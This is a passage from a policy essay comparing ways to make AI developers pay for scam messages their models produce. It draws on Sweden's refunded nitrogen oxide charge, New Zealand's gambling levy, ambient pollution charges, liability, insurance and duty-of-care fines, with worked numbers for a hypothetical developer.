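The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) puts the refund for 2024 at 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour. Operators therefore got back more than they paid on any boiler that emitted less than about 0.17 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, as 113 of the 415 units did. The agency spent about 11 million kronor on administration, or 2% of the 573 million it charged. Because the operators as a group get their money back, they had less reason to oppose a high rate. In 1990, France introduced a charge at about 1% of the Swedish rate, without requiring continuous metering, and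 researchers found no measurable effect on emissions.

In Sweden, nitrogen oxide emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in about three years and by half between 1992 and 2007. Emission limits for individual plants also played a part, but most plants went well below their limits. The Swedish agency reports that nitrogen oxides from industrial combustion have halved since 1990, while those from industrial processes outside the charge have fallen by only about 18%. Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues (2015) found that the charge sped up the adoption of equipment that cleans exhaust gases after combustion.

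According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, about a third of the early emission reductions cost little or nothing. Once operators could see their emissions on a meter, they adjusted the air supply and temperature to lower them, along with the other settings they were already tuning. AI developers that had to properly measure the scams their models produce might find similarly cheap ways to reduce them.

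Progress later stopped. In 2024, emissions per unit of energy were 57% below their original level, but no lower than in 2014. In its report on 2021, the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency concluded that many companies didn't have enough incentive to cut further. Some had responded weakly from the start. Chemical and food plants would have minimized their costs by emitting about 100 kilograms per gigawatt-hour, but in 1996 they still averaged 235, perhaps because energy was a side issue for them.

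### A default for the invented developer

Suppose the law presumes that 0.5% of a developer's outputs are fake bank messages, which is five times the 0.1% expected under the levy, a margin similar to Sweden's. The hypothetical developer would owe $5 million a month, half its revenue. If it opened its logs to the audit described earlier and paid the $30,000 for labeling, it would owe about $1 million instead. The tax office would no longer have to compel access, because the developer would save money by granting it.

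The default can also give the developer a reason to pay for a more accurate count. Suppose the office bills it for the highest number of scams that is plausible given the sample. If the developer blocks every flagged output, the labelers read 59,000 of the delivered outputs and find about six scams, and the top of the plausible range is 221,000. With ten times as many labels, they would find about 60, and the top of the range would fall to about 131,000. This would save the developer $90,000 a month, so it would buy the extra 531,000 labels at 9 cents each but not at 50 cents. Either way, it would pay more than the $100,000 of damage it does, because the count would still be uncertain.

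Sweden's rule for broken meters works less well here, because a service that keeps no records may well attract scammers, whereas a broken meter doesn't make a plant burn dirtier fuel. In the earlier example, a fifth of the developer's outputs went to customers whose data it didn't keep, and those outputs contained 400,000 of the million scams. Billing that fifth at one and a half times the rate in the other outputs gives 225,000 scams, which is far too low. The multiplier would have to be about 2.7.

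Refunding the levy in proportion to output would be a mistake. A developer with 40% of the industry's outputs would get back 40 cents of every dollar it paid, so preventing a scam would save it only 60 cents, and it would leave 1.4 million scams instead of 1 million. This matters less in Sweden, where no single owner has ever produced more than 12% of the energy. The refund would also reward padding. If it came to 0.1 cents per output, a developer could profit by generating millions of worthless outputs for less than that each. A boiler owner can't do this, because the boiler has to deliver heat or power that someone uses. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner also point out that a company that shares a cheap way to cut emissions helps its competitors and shrinks its own refund. A levy on AI should not give developers the same reason to keep safety techniques secret.

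In the United States, courts might strike down the default. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court considered a California property tax exemption for veterans who swore that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. It held that the state could not make taxpayers prove that they hadn't engaged in criminal speech. A rule that presumes millions of a company's outputs are criminal until the company shows otherwise looks similar. The legislature could try to present the default as a penalty for keeping poor records, and Sweden's default partly works that way. In 2024, 19 Swedish plants broke the metering rules, mostly by failing to check their instruments properly each month.

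The greater weakness is that the default requires a measurement that the developer's own classifier can't provide. The scheme gives developers a strong reason to accept an outside audit, but the office must still run an audit it trusts.

### Harm measured where it lands

Banks know how much their customers lose to fake notices, and hospitals know how many patients arrive after harming themselves. Developers control neither set of records, but turning a total into a bill for one company is difficult.

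New Zealand does something like this with gambling. Its Gambling Act 2003 makes several sectors, including casinos, the lottery and operators of gaming machines in pubs and clubs, cover the cost of public services for problem gamblers. In simplified form, each sector's rate is:

levy rate = [(share of spending × *W*₁ + share of people seeking help × *W*₂) × cost of services ± correction for earlier years] ÷ expected spending in the sector

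The two weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, add up to 1. Suppose they are 30% and 70%, and the services cost $10 million. A sector with 40% of gamblers' spending and 50% of people seeking help owes $4.7 million. If its share of people seeking help falls to 40%, it owes $4 million.

The total stays at $10 million, so the other sectors pay the $700,000 difference. If every sector halved its harm, their shares would stay the same, and the levy would fall only if the government cut the budget. A single casino also gains little from protecting its own customers, because the rate applies to the whole sector. A sector that advertised the helpline might raise its own rate. The formula also depends on people knowing what hurt them. A gambler can tell a counselor that he lost his money on slot machines, but someone who fell for a fake bank notice doesn't know which model wrote it, or whether a model did.

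Kathleen Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988) proposes a way to charge polluters when an inspector can measure their total pollution but not what each one contributed, as when many farms drain into one lake. Each farm pays the full marginal damage for every unit of total pollution above a target and receives the same amount for every unit below it. The regulator can also add a fixed penalty when the total exceeds the target.

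Suppose there are five developers like the invented one, and the target is 5 million scams a month in total. Each developer pays $1 for every scam above the target, no matter whose model produced it. One more scam costs the developer that produced it $1, so each developer stops at 1 million. The total is then exactly 5 million and nobody owes anything. No one has to inspect outputs or read users' conversations.

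The charge also accounts for leakage. If half of the scams a developer prevents reappear on an open-weight model, preventing two lowers the total by only one, so each prevented scam saves the developer 50 cents. That saving matches the net benefit if scams do the same damage when they come from the open-weight model.

But the developers pay for each other's failures. If one of them made no effort and produced 2 million scams, each of the five would owe $1 million, a total of $5 million for $1 million of extra damage. They would also pay for scams that no model wrote. If models account for a tenth of the losses, total losses are $50 million a month, and a 5% rise for any reason would add $2.5 million to each bill. It would be hard to persuade a court, or anyone else, that a careful developer should pay that. The five could also agree to prevent more scams than is worth the expense, because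 every scam costs them $5 as a group.

The total would have to come from bank records, because losses are too rare to measure with a survey. In the earlier example, one message in 500 causes a loss, so 5 million messages cause 10,000 losses a month. In a country of 250 million adults, a monthly survey would have to reach about 9.6 million people to find enough victims for an estimate within 10%. Hospital records might show a rise in self-harm, but it would have many possible causes besides chatbots.

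Segerson's charge suits a harm that is well recorded and caused mostly by a small group of developers. Bank fraud is well recorded, but it has too many other causes.

### Liability and insurance

A court doesn't need to know the average damage from a scam, because it sees what one victim lost. Steven Shavell makes this the main advantage of liability in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011). To set the right tax, a government has to predict harm using every factor that affects it, but in practice the government can use only a few. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to consider every factor it knows about. In the earlier example, where personalized scams did $9.10 of damage each and generic ones did 10 cents, full liability would charge the right amount for both without anyone having to define "personalized".

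Liability is weak because many injurers are never sued. Someone who loses $500 can't afford a lawsuit, and first has to discover which model wrote the message. Suppose lawsuits recover 5% of the damage from the invented developer. Each scam then costs it 5 cents on average, so it leaves 1.95 million scams a month in place, almost as many as with no law. Shavell proposes using both liability and a tax, with the tax set equal to the expected harm that liability misses, here 95 cents per scam.

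That gap is large for fraud. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People hurt by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. But the directive covers only injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, not money stolen from a bank account. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

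In the United States, the prominent lawsuits against AI companies concern deaths, defamation and sexual images. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but a victim still has to prove that the developer is responsible for what a thief did with its model. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a 2025 proposal that would instead protect developers from suits over misuse if they met safety standards certified by private bodies. If developers had that protection, the tax on each scam would have to return to the full $1.

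Insurance could turn occasional large court judgments into a regular charge. An insurer that expected to pay for a developer's harm would inspect the developer's safeguards and raise the premium if they were weak. It might inspect them more carefully than a tax office would, because its own money would be at stake. But it would charge only for losses that it expected a court to make the developer pay, so if 95% of the damage never led to a claim, the premium would not cover that share.

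Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks instead of pricing them. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. Specialists such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offer separate policies. These are mostly for businesses that use AI and worry about its mistakes, so they are a poor guide to the cost of insuring a developer against its users' crimes.

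A developer might not have enough money to pay for a very large harm, and its insurance might not cover the rest. *AI Cap-and-Trade* suggests a deposit that a company gets back with interest after a set period if its model has caused no safety issues. This would at least secure the money in advance. It wouldn't work for scams, because the invented developer would lose its deposit with the first scam, and the deposit would then give it no reason to prevent the next million. A deposit makes more sense for attack instructions, where a single failure may cause all the harm. Liability in general works best where victims are few, badly hurt and able to identify the model, as with a false accusation or a death after months of conversation.

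### Fines for breaking a duty of care

A law can instead require specific precautions and fine developers that don't take them. An inspector can check whether a company runs a fraud filter, keeps its logs and tests new models before release, and doesn't have to decide whether any particular output is harmful. In Weitzman's example of a leaking mine, it is likewise easier to inspect the equipment than to measure the leak.

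Such a penalty can require little measurement. In November 2025, the British regulator Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which operated a "nudification" site, £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. Ofcom didn't have to count the images or establish who had consented. But the fine would have been the same if the site had made ten times as many images, and age checks don't protect an adult whose picture another adult uploads.

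A fine also has to be large enough to outweigh the savings from ignoring the duty. Halving its scams would cost the invented developer $0.5 million a month, so if inspectors discover a failure in one month out of ten, the fine has to exceed $5 million. California's law on frontier AI developers, which took effect in January 2026, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. At the same chance of discovery, the developer would expect to pay at most $100,000 a month. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a developer with $120 million in yearly revenue would be £18 million.

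A duty that limits the number of scams needs as much auditing as a tax, so it loses its practical advantage. Macho-Stadler finds that, with the same chance of an audit, a tax leads to less pollution than a limit enforced by fines, because a firm under a limit can report the permitted amount for free and risks a penalty only on the excess.

Suppose the limit is 1 million scams, the audit chance is 2%, and the fine rises with the square of the excess, as in the earlier example of false returns. The developer prevents scams until stopping one more would cost more than it saves in expected fines, which leaves about 1.63 million. Under the $1 levy with the same audits and fine formula, it left 1.24 million, even though it declared none of them.

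A duty to take precautions is therefore most useful where inspectors can check the precautions themselves. Its main weakness, which a required classifier score shares, is that a developer that complies has no reason to do more. The required precautions can also become outdated as thieves change their methods, and the companies that learn this first have little reason to tell the regulator.

For fake bank messages, the five alternatives compare as follows.

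| What the government charges for | Can the developer move the measure without reducing harm? | Does the charge fall when harm falls? | Cost to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens or revenue | Hardly, if the law taxes the higher of the two | Only if the developer sells less | Very low, since billing records exist |
| A high default, reduced for a proven count | Only by misleading the audit | Yes, as far as the audit can show it | High, but the developer can be made to pay |
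| Total harm in bank records | Hardly | Yes, but it also rises with other people's scams | Low where banks already keep records |
| Harm proved in court | Partly, by making outputs hard to trace | Yes, for the few losses that lead to a claim | High per case |
| Breaches of a duty of care | Yes, by meeting the rule and doing no more | Only until the developer complies | Low for equipment, high for a limit on scams |
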